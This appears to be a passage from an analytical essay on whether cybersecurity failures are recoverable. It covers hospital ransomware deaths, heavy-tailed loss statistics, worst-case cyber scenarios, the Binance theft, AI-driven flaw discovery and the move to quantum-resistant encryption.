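The definition also explains why Geer takes little comfort from a quiet period. As people fix the known risks, bad events become rarer. People then assume they are safe and depend more heavily on the system, so the next bad event does more harm. Odlyzko treats decades without a disaster as evidence that muddling through works, but in Geer's view dependence may have built up during those decades. The four incidents cannot settle this disagreement, but they show how much dependence has grown. The worm of 1988 mainly interrupted research, while the faulty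 update of 2024 grounded planes and postponed surgeries.

Geer describes three strategies for reducing the risk:

- **Pause.** People stop adding new technology until they have found and removed the risks already in the system. Geer thinks this is the easiest strategy technically and the hardest politically. Microsoft did something similar in the early 2000s, when it held back new products and started some over.
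- **Make failures ever rarer.** The average time between failures would approach infinity. Geer thinks this requires a discipline that companies will adopt only under threat of force, and much less innovation.
- **Make repairs ever faster.** The average repair time would approach zero. People are too slow for that, so machines would have to make the repairs without human supervision, and Geer compares the result to runaway trains.

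Engineers often combine the last two in one measure:

share of time working = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A system that runs for 99 days between failures and takes one day to repair works 99% of the time. Doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises this to about 99.5%. Faster repair therefore looks as good as fewer failures, and it is often cheaper.

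But the measure leaves out correlation. Suppose each of 100 hospitals is down for one day in every 100. If the outages are spread evenly, one hospital is down at a time and the other 99 can take its patients. If all 100 hospitals go down on the same day, none can take another's patients, although each hospital still works 99% of the time.

The CrowdStrike outage also gives some support to Geer's worry about automatic repair. CrowdStrike used rapid content updates to respond to new attacks without waiting for a new version of Falcon. Because these updates went out so quickly, the faulty file reached customers before anyone noticed the problem. Releasing updates in stages reduces this danger but is slower.

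### Paper, cash and other manual fallbacks

Geer prefers manual methods to other kinds of diversity because a paper form and a cash box seldom fail for the same reason as a computer, or as each other. These methods already exist and are paid for, and Geer argues that a society that let them disappear could not afford to rebuild them. When Geer was writing, Massachusetts was the only US state that required shops to accept cash. Geer also praised a US Senate bill that proposed running the most critical infrastructure by disconnected, non-digital means.

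People must also practise manual methods. Geer's main example is aviation, where autopilots have eroded some pilots' ability to fly by hand. In 2013 the magazine Aviation Week called for crews to log a minimum number of hand-flown take-offs and landings every six months.

Fallbacks helped limit the damage in the two most disruptive of the four incidents. Maersk's staff handled most of its cargo by hand, and London taxi drivers took cash during the CrowdStrike outage. Cash worked as a backup for card readers because enough people still carried it or could get to a cash machine, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. This kind of structural protection can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

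Paper records can keep a hospital partly running during a cyberattack. In October 2026, an attack hit Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska. Staff switched to paper and kept the emergency room open while they replaced computers and the network, but the hospital sent critical patients elsewhere, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). The same month, a cybersecurity issue led a larger system, the University of New Mexico Health System, to tell people not to come to its main hospital. It also diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

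When a hospital's computers go down, nurses can still record blood pressure on paper, but a CT scan has no paper substitute. *Hacked to Pieces*, a study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found that outpatient imaging revenue fell by an average of 44% in the first week, the largest fall of any service. During a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses at one hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

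### Has anyone died from a cyberattack?

Schneier reprinted the abstract of Odlyzko's essay in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*. He agreed with Odlyzko about the past but worried that computers able to act physically would make security "a matter of life and death". Lewis wrote the following year that "No one has ever died from a cyberattack", but later evidence contradicts this claim.

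In June 2024 ransomware disabled computers at Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for hospitals and doctors in London. Two hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. A year later, one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. According to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025), the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case of health officials publicly confirming a link between a cyberattack and a death.

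The hospital did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived. But its finding shows how such deaths can escape notice, because they look ordinary until someone investigates the delay. The count of other injuries from the Synnovis attack also rose. Official figures in November 2024 listed no cases of severe harm, but data that Bloomberg News obtained two months later listed two.

Statistics can reveal deaths that no single investigation would. McGlave and colleagues identified 74 ransomware attacks, affecting 163 hospitals, between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for most older Americans. They studied patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because the hospital could not have chosen those patients in response to it. They compared them with patients who had left during the previous five weeks. Patients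 in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so they made the same comparison at hospitals that were not attacked and subtracted that difference.

In the working paper, the attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.77 percentage points, or about a fifth, compared with other hospitals in the same state, a result slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published a revised version in an economics journal. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives a rise of 34–38%.

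That amounts to an estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, according to SecureWorld (2024), and more if other patients died too. But the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients who died may have had only a short time to live. The attacks would still have contributed to those deaths by bringing them forward.

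Some evidence predates Lewis's statement. In November 2019, Krebs on Security (2019) described a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. After a breach, there were as many as 36 additional deaths a year for every 10,000 heart attacks, and patients with suspected heart attacks waited 2.7 minutes longer for a heart tracing. But the breaches included events such as lost laptops as well as attacks, and the researchers linked the delays to the hospitals' efforts to fix their security, so some of the harm may have come from those efforts.

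Lewis's statement was therefore probably false when he wrote it, and it is even harder to defend now. This evidence is still consistent with his broader claim that no cyberattack has caused casualties and destruction on a large scale.

The hospital study also shows a structural limit on the damage. Nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that the attacked hospitals could not treat, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those neighbours. The neighbours could take these patients because their own computers were still running. The attacked hospitals returned to their usual number of patients within two to three weeks. Synnovis served several hospital groups, so one attack delayed blood tests at all of them, and a neighbour that used the same laboratory could not help much with testing.

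### Which limits depend on the attacker?

Many of the limits on the damage would disappear with a different attacker. The SolarWinds intruders spared their victims' computers because they wanted to read the files. Ransomware gangs offer to restore files because they want payment. NotPetya's makers chose a Ukrainian tax program instead of one that companies use worldwide. Deterrence works only on an attacker who can imagine being caught and has something to lose. Bugs and built-in shutdown features limit the damage only when the attacker's code contains them.

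The SolarWinds attacker's shortage of skilled people, which helped keep down the number of victims, also belongs in this group. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* argues that this limit is already weakening because AI is beginning to automate hacking.

Other limits would hold whatever caused the failure, so they don't require anyone to guess who the next attacker will be or what that attacker will want. They include separate networks, different kinds of software, offline copies, manual procedures that people still practise, and helpers whose own systems still work. Odlyzko made a similar point about recovery in the interview with Communications of the ACM, saying that restoring a network is much the same job whether a cyberattack or a solar storm brought it down.

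An opponent who knows about these protections can try to defeat them, for example by corrupting the backups or attacking those likely to help. That takes more planning than attacking an unprotected network, and more steps have to succeed. The protections also need upkeep, which is easy to neglect when nobody thinks of them as protection.

People can turn some accidental limits into designed ones. A company can keep an offline copy of its directory, which Maersk had only because of a power cut, and a hospital can rehearse working on paper. But defenders cannot control whether the next worm carries destructive code.

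## How much do past losses say about the worst case?

Cyber catastrophes since 1998 have cost about $350 billion altogether, roughly what natural disasters can cost in a single year. The world economy absorbed those losses without much trouble. But a few very large events make up most of the total, and when losses follow that pattern, the worst event so far can be far smaller than the worst possible one.

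### A list of 24 cyber catastrophes

Insurers have long kept databases of what hurricanes and earthquakes cost, but no equivalent existed for cyber events. To fill the gap, *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit many organisations at once. Johansmeyer estimates that the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, cost $1.4 billion, but the list leaves it out because it had only one direct victim. Raising the threshold to $1 billion would have removed two events from an already short list.

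The 24 estimates add up to about $356 billion. Four email worms from the early 2000s (ILOVEYOU, Klez, SoBig and MyDoom) account for 61% of that, and SoBig and MyDoom cost about $73 billion each. NotPetya cost $13 billion in 2025 dollars. The four most recent events, including the CrowdStrike outage, cost between $1 billion and $1.7 billion each.

Johansmeyer collected 93 published estimates of these losses from 20 sources and chose or calculated one figure for each event. The choice mattered little when the estimates for an event were close together, but when they were far apart, he judged which source was more credible. Many of the estimates came from popular articles listing the worst viruses in history, which did not explain how anyone had reached the figures. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he found only a range from $250 million to "Several Billion", settled on $1 billion, and called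 the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

Some of Johansmeyer's choices rest on better evidence. In 2023 thieves stole data from organisations that used MOVEit, a file-transfer program. One estimate put the cost at $15.8 billion. Analysts reached such high figures by multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. Johansmeyer pointed out in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that this method would give one victim, the reinsurance company Wilton Re, a loss of about $200 million. That was nearly 80% of its life and health premiums in 2023, yet the company had announced no such loss. After talking to insurance executives, he settled on $1 billion for the whole event.

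For the CrowdStrike outage, he used an estimate of $1.7 billion instead of Parametrix's $5.4 billion because the higher figure conflicted with what insurers expected to pay. Parametrix counted only large American companies, so if its method was sound, his figure is much too low, but using Parametrix's figure would change the total by only about 1%.

The early worms affect the total far more. SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen make up 57% of it, and for all four Johansmeyer relied on or was guided by figures from Mi2g, a British security firm. Other experts accused Mi2g of spreading fear, and a June 2004 post to a mailing list for network operators, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, called the firm well known but "not necessarily well respected". The post also gave Mi2g's estimate for MyDoom as $22.6 billion, while Johansmeyer cites one of $38.5 billion. If Mi2g's figures were double the true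 losses, the total would fall to about $254 billion.

Johansmeyer knows how insurers count losses. He spent seven years running Property Claim Services, a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates what disasters cost the insurance industry, and developed its first tools for cyber losses. He is now a reinsurance broker, arranging insurance for insurers. He says in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) that this work includes some cyber business and that he researches how exaggerated fears keep investors' money out of cyber insurance. So he has a professional interest in finding that the losses are manageable, but he published the underlying estimates and invited others to challenge his choices.

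### Comparison with natural disasters

*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) puts the cost of natural disasters from 1998 to 2021 at about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times Johansmeyer's total for cyber catastrophes at the time, $310 billion. He has given two figures for natural disasters in 2024 alone, $320 billion in the journal article and $635.8 billion in the slides. The lower figure is nearly as much as cyber catastrophes cost over 27 years, and the higher figure is much more.

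He again attributes the gap to how much easier cyber damage is to undo. In 2021 Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles in Louisiana and left 1.1 million people without electricity for over a week. Workers had to reach and replace each pole. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people for no more than six hours.

If the early cyber estimates were exaggerated, the true gap is even wider. But the list covers only a small part of what cyberattacks cost. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) cites an estimate that cybercrime cost $1 trillion worldwide in 2020. If that is even roughly right, ordinary cybercrime cost more in that one year than all 24 catastrophes did in 27 years.

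Money is also a poor measure of some harms. The SolarWinds intrusion let a foreign government read American officials' email for months, but it is not on the list because it cost less than $200 million, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*. These totals also leave out the deaths linked to attacks on hospitals.

If the early estimates were exaggerated, that would also weaken Johansmeyer's conclusion that cyber catastrophes have become much less severe. About 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, the period for which he relied most on Mi2g, so some of the decline may reflect a change in who made the estimates. The smaller losses since 2008 are easier to believe because several better-documented events support them.

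### How heavy is the tail?

Researchers often describe heavy-tailed losses with a power law:

share of losses larger than x = (m / x)ᵃ

Here m is the smallest loss the pattern applies to, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1, losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion, and if a is 0.5, they are about a third as common.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but the average of past losses keeps rising as the record gets longer, because occasionally one loss outweighs most of those before it. An insurer that based its prices on the past average would eventually charge far too little.

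Hill's estimator, a common way to estimate the exponent, uses only the largest losses. If the four largest are $800 million, $400 million, $200 million and $100 million, dividing the first three by the fourth gives 8, 4 and 2. The natural logarithms of these ratios average about 1.39, so the estimated exponent is 1 divided by 1.39, or about 0.72.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 were usable, because the others lacked a known loss or details about the company. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million but the median was $530,000. Most of the estimated exponents were below 0.5, which indicates an extremely heavy tail.

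Eling and colleagues used the same database and two others, and most of their exponents were also below 1. They checked whether the data over-represented large losses by comparing incidents from the six months before and after American states required companies to report breaches. If companies had previously hidden small incidents, the typical reported incident should have become smaller once the laws took effect, but they found no consistent change.

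However, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found that losses in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, had a heavy tail but a finite average. The difference from commercial databases may be due to the victims each source covers. Commercial databases draw on news reports, courts and regulators, which are more likely to deal with big companies, while anyone can complain to the police.

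These studies mostly measured what an incident cost one organisation. A worldwide catastrophe combines many such losses at once, as when the hidden dependence on shared software that Geer described makes thousands of businesses fail together. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. A hand check of 600 of the claims found four errors.

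Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, because an insurance payment does not show the full loss. The tail exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the largest they measured. Assuming MOVEit cost $2 billion, they estimated that such an event would cost $200 billion and happen about once every 206 years.

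That figure is very uncertain. It is the average of 10,000 random resamplings of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average. A few resamplings with very long waits pull the average up. Starting from a MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, an exponent of exactly 0.74 gives a wait of about 127 years for one 100 times as large. Two other curves also fitted the data at least as well as a power law, and both predict that very large events are rarer. The study used Johansmeyer's loss estimates to set its scale and acknowledges his guidance, so it doesn't independently confirm his work.

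### How often would a $1 trillion event happen?

Suppose events costing at least $10 billion happen once a decade and losses follow a power law. The average wait for a larger event is:

wait = 10 years × (size / $10 billion)ᵃ

A $1 trillion event is 100 times as large as a $10 billion one. The average wait between $1 trillion events would be 1,000 years with an exponent of 1, about 300 years with Henderson and colleagues' exponent of 0.74, and 100 years with 0.5. The chance of at least one in the next 25 years would be about 2% with an exponent of 1, 8% with 0.74 and 22% with 0.5.

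It is reasonable to start by assuming that a cyber event costing at least $10 billion happens once a decade. Ten events on Johansmeyer's list cost that much in 2025 dollars, but only one of them, NotPetya, happened after 2008. The exponent matters more than this rate, and the studies above disagree about it enough to change the answer tenfold.

The formula also assumes that the same pattern continues far beyond the data, so statistics about past losses do not measure the most damage an attack could do. The largest loss on the list is $73 billion, and a $1 trillion event would be almost 14 times as large. Losses might level off before reaching that size because people react. Henderson and colleagues note that during NotPetya, companies it had not reached began switching off their computers by hand. But a war could bring attacks unlike any in the record.

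### Worst cases built from scenarios

Another approach is to imagine an attack and add up the damage. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both helped measure Slammer, did this in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They assumed a well-funded attacker trying to cause as much damage as possible. Their worm would spread through widely used Windows services, corrupt files and wipe disks, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004).

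It would also overwrite the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. A machine with a ruined BIOS will not start even from a clean disk, so people would have to repair the hardware before they could restore any data. Weaver and Paxson checked the manuals for seven common BIOS systems and two motherboards, and found that software could overwrite all of them under the default settings.

They estimated the direct damage at $50 billion or more under cautious assumptions, and at $103 billion in their higher estimate. At the inflation rate Johansmeyer uses, the range would be about $96 billion to $197 billion in 2025 dollars. The mailing-list post that criticised Mi2g was also sceptical of these estimates. It argued that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, so doing it once more might not cost much extra.

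Weaver and Paxson's estimate also casts doubt on the figures for the early worms. Mi2g estimated that SoBig, which spread by email and did not wipe disks, cost $37.1 billion. That is about three-quarters of Weaver and Paxson's lower estimate of $50 billion for a worm designed to destroy as many computers as possible. Either Mi2g's figure was far too high or the worst-case worm would have cost much more than $50 billion.

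Later scenarios differ even more widely:

| Estimate | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Six extreme attacks (2023) | A model from disaster economics | $0.7 billion to $35 billion |
| Worst-case worm (2004) | Damage per computer, added up | $50 billion to $103 billion |
| Henderson and colleagues (2026) | Power law fitted to insurance claims | $200 billion, about once in 206 years |
| Lloyd's blackout scenario (2015) | Attack on the north-eastern US power grid | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
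| Lloyd's financial scenario (2023) | Attack on the global financial system | $3.5 trillion over five years |

Martin Eling and two colleagues modelled the six attacks in the first row in the North American Actuarial Journal. Eling later wrote in the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that insurers could generally cover losses of that size, though the uncertainty was significant. Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, commissioned the last two scenarios. The Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion is 100 times the top of Eling's range.

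Johansmeyer finds the $3.5 trillion figure hard to believe because it is more than ten times the cost of all past cyber catastrophes combined. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems when losses are heavy-tailed, because one new event can cost far more than all the earlier ones. In early 2000, his list would have contained two events, which together cost $5.2 billion in 2025 dollars. ILOVEYOU struck that May and cost $32.3 billion, about six times their combined cost. His other objection, that Lloyd's had little data to extrapolate from, is stronger.

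Even a $3.5 trillion loss would probably be survivable. Spread over five years, it is $700 billion a year, close to the higher of Johansmeyer's two figures for natural disasters in 2024. But the comparison assumes that banks and governments could still pay for repairs, and an attack on the financial system might interfere with that.

### What 38 quiet years can rule out

No cyber event since the Morris worm has brought down governments or supplies of food and power across much of the world. The worm was 38 years ago. If the yearly chance of such an event is p, and the years are independent and alike, the chance of seeing none in 38 years is:

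(1 − p)³⁸

If the yearly chance of an event is 1%, the chance of 38 years without one is 68%, but if the yearly chance is 8%, it falls to about 4%. Statisticians usually reject a value that would make the observed record less than 5% likely, so they would reject a yearly chance much above 8%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years without an event, gives almost the same limit (3/38, or about 7.9%).

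The 8% yearly chance is an upper limit, and the true chance could be far lower. But at 8% a year, a civilisation-scale disaster would be more likely than not within ten years, so the lack of one so far offers little reassurance on its own. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without such a disaster. Anyone who believes the risk is that low needs other evidence, such as what attackers can reach and how quickly people can make repairs.

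The years also differ, since no attack on the small Internet of 1988 could have stopped the world's food supply. If only the 16 years since 2010 count, the limit rises to 3/16, or about 19%. Smaller incidents add some information by showing which protections held, but they cannot show how well those protections would work against something much larger.

### Events that would leave nobody to record them

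The calculation works only if someone would have recorded the disaster. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so people looking back will always find that it has not happened, however likely it was. This is a selection effect, which means that how evidence reaches people determines what they can find in it.

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds. The yearly chance of extinction is 1% in half of them and 10% in the other half. After 38 years, about 341 of the safer worlds and 9 of the dangerous ones still have people. Historians in all 350 worlds report that no extinction has occurred.

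Some philosophers think those historians have learned nothing about the risk, because they could only have observed survival. Others think they should reason like an outsider who picks one of the 350 surviving worlds at random, and who would be 97% confident of having picked a safer one. On the second view, survival is ordinary evidence, but this depends on comparing worlds that have inhabitants with worlds that don't, and there is no agreed way to do that.

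The selection effect hardly matters for ordinary cyber losses, because even a $1 trillion attack would leave plenty of people to count the damage. A bankrupt company may disappear from a database, but its insurers, creditors and former customers still know what happened. The effect becomes serious only when a disaster could kill nearly everyone who might have reported it. So the fact that no trillion-dollar cyberattack has happened is real but weak evidence that such attacks are rare. It is much harder to interpret the fact that humanity has not gone extinct.

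### Does the past still resemble the present?

All these estimates assume that future losses will come from much the same process as past ones. Eling and colleagues found that this assumption was partly true up to 2020. The number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, but the typical loss per incident had not clearly increased.

More incidents still mean more risk, even if each is no worse than before. If the number of events doubles and the exponent stays the same, the average wait for a $1 trillion event halves. With an exponent of 0.74, the largest loss in a typical decade also becomes about 2.5 times as large.

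More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, the number roughly doubled. Exploited flaws made up 1.4% of 100,000, or 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. The damage did not necessarily double, because many of these flaws may have been in little-used software. Finding a flaw can also make people safer if they fix it before an attacker learns of it.

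Repairs have not kept up with the flaws AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) described VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. The list marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the list doesn't show as fixed. But AI can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, while a small team of maintainers still has to test each repair.

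In *Who Pays?*, CSIS expects the costs of AI-powered attacks to fall unevenly, citing large differences in what organisations can spend on security. It also notes that attackers need only one working method to cause billions of dollars in damage.

Researchers used AI models from OpenAI and Google to help find two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes.

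The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

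Attackers may have used the flaws unnoticed during the five days without a reported mass attack, as the SolarWinds intruders used Orion for almost nine months. But the response does show people limiting the worst possible damage before an attack, by accepting a short interruption to avoid a possible break-in. They could do this because they had a warning, unlike the companies that NotPetya reached through M.E.Doc.

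## Is security manageable only because its failures have been recoverable?

People do manage some security risks with irreversible failures, but they do most of the work before anything fails and pay more for it. When failures are recoverable, they can manage the risk more cheaply by releasing imperfect systems and repairing them after they fail.

### Three readings of "only"

The claim that security is manageable only because its failures have been recoverable has at least three possible meanings.

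| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | People can manage a risk only if they can recover from its failures. | A risk that people have managed although its failures are permanent |
| Cost | Recovery lets people get by with little prevention. If nobody can undo a failure, people must do much more beforehand. | A field where failures are permanent and people still do well by waiting for them and making repairs |
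| Help | Recovery makes security easier to manage. | Evidence that people do equally well, for the same effort, when they cannot recover |

It is hard to doubt that the ability to recover helps make security manageable, since the surviving copy of Maersk's directory plainly saved the company work. But strong passwords also help, so saying that recovery helps doesn't give it any special importance. The dispute is over whether security would be unmanageable without recovery or only more expensive.

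### Lampson's case for undoing damage

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, asked why almost all computer systems were still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of security research. His main answer was that protection costs money and gets in the way of work, so people pay only for as much as their past losses seem to justify. Those losses had been small, so most people bought little protection.

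Lampson thought this was mostly sensible. Houses are easy to break into, and what deters burglars is the risk of jail more than the lock. By the same reasoning, detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. Lampson weighs the cost of protection against the risk of loss:

risk of loss = chance of a loss × cost of recovering from it

Suppose an accounting firm has a 5% chance each year of losing its file server to an attack, and restoring the server from tape would cost $20,000. The risk is $1,000 a year, so a security service that costs $10,000 a year is not worth buying. Now suppose the firm has no usable tape, and losing the server would put it out of business. If the firm is worth $2 million, the same 5% chance is a risk of $100,000 a year, and the service is well worth buying if it prevents most attacks.

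Lampson (2009) wrote in a later column that the financial system's main security tool is the ability to undo an action. If a bank keeps good records and can reverse a payment or punish the person who made it, it can give people a lot of freedom and deal with misbehaviour afterwards. Lampson called this approach "retroactive security" in the slides for a 2015 talk, *Perspectives on Security*. It focuses on what has happened instead of the many things that might.

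Lampson noted that undoing damage does not help with stolen secrets. In national security, the stakes are also higher and no court can punish the attackers, so avoiding mistakes is more important.

For everyone else, Lampson suggested keeping two separate machines. People could use one freely on the internet and reset it if anything went wrong. The other would hold whatever they could not bear to lose or reveal, and would accept data only from sources they could hold to account. This is close to the cost reading, because people would focus on protecting what they could not restore.

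### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had used fake job interviews to persuade one of its engineers to download malware, according to Birchall's *The weaknesses that cost Binance $6.3 billion are already hitting Europe’s banks* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

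A bank keeps its own record of who owns what and can correct it. Cryptocurrencies use a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep. Those computers accept any transfer signed with the right secret key, and normally nobody has the authority to cancel it afterwards. *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), a newsletter article, says the thieves' transfers had valid signatures. Stolen cryptocurrency is also easier to launder than ordinary money. *Learning the Hard Way* (Fischer, 2026), an article for the campaign group Better Markets, points out that owners use pseudonyms, some services mix coins to hide their origin, and trading never closes.

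Part of the money was easier to stop because it was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The company can freeze them remotely. Tether, the largest issuer, said it had frozen more than $1.5 billion, and Circle, another issuer, froze about $825 million. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer who can freeze them. In about 20 minutes, the thieves swapped $325 million of Tether's tokens for roughly $285 million of ether, losing 12% of the value partly because they were in a hurry.

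The thieves then moved the money through about 12,000 accounts, starting a new one every 25 seconds. By late November the issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion, and launderers were still moving the rest, according to Reuters' *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). The US Department of Justice is seeking forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion of the frozen money, according to its announcement, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). In such cases a judge decides who has a legitimate claim to the money, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

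### What contained the effects

The thieves kept control of one of Binance's wallets and took newly arriving deposits six more times, the last of them more than three hours after the initial theft. Binance suspended all customer withdrawals for two days and began replacing the stolen coins from an emergency fund, an insurance fund and its treasury. By mid-November it had replaced about 98% of them, according to Birchall. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reported that Binance said it had replaced them all.

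When withdrawals resumed, customers took out $4.72 billion more than they put in. Binance said this was about 3% of the assets on its platform, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). That implies the platform held roughly $157 billion and the thieves had taken about 4% of it. If they had taken half, Binance could hardly have covered the loss from its reserves.

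Binance will probably never get back much of the money, but its customers got their coins back and cryptocurrency trading continued. A loss can therefore be permanent for the victim while nearly everyone else recovers. Similarly, the theft of secrets by spies through SolarWinds cannot be undone, but the organisations they stole from carried on working.

Replacing the coins did not reverse the theft, however, and Binance's reserves cannot undo any harm done with the stolen money. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said that recovering more of the money would be "incredibly difficult" and that North Korea uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction.

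This loss was one of many. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion between 2021 and 2026, according to Greig. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million. The industry has survived these thefts, but it is not clear that it has them under control.

Less than a week after the Binance theft, the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa disclosed that hackers had taken about €100 million. Vivien Mura of the security company Orange Cyberdefense told Birchall that banks can block or reverse payments, but crypto platforms cannot. Mura said this makes banks better at recovering from an attack, but not necessarily better at preventing one. The cost reading would predict this, since a bank that can undo a bad payment has less need to prevent it.

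Some exchanges make up for this with stronger prevention. They split control of a key between several parties, so that breaking into one computer isn't enough to approve a transfer. Owners can also keep their keys offline, which makes the coins harder to steal but slower to spend.

The Binance theft refutes the necessity reading if it means that each victim must be able to recover what it lost. But the theft never threatened society, so it does not refute the claim that society must be able to recover. Risks with wider and more lasting effects are a better test of that claim.

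### Changing encryption before anyone can break it

When two computers set up a private connection over the internet, they first agree on a secret key. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the effects of quantum physics, could solve them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large.

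The danger starts earlier, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. A software update at that point would protect new messages but not the recorded ones. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone has a suitable quantum computer.

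Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years (x), and the hospital finishes changing its encryption in 2035, nine years from now (y). If someone builds the machine in 2040, z is 14 years, less than the 34-year sum of x and y. Anyone who had recorded the hospital's traffic between 2015 and 2035 could then read records that were still supposed to be secret. Changing the encryption today would protect only what the hospital sends from now on.

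NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures. In a draft transition plan that November, NIST proposed to discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid all vulnerable ones after 2035. The NSA generally requires new equipment supplied for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from January 2027.

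Some developers moved before the standards were ready. The messaging app Signal, for example, added quantum-resistant protection in 2023. Signatures are usually less urgent than secret messages, because a forger needs the quantum computer while people still trust the old signature, so organisations can replace most signatures at any time before the machine exists. Whether the harm can be undone therefore affects even which protections people replace first.

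In 2024 the White House estimated that changing federal systems to resist an attack that nobody can yet carry out would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. The estimate excludes systems used for national security.

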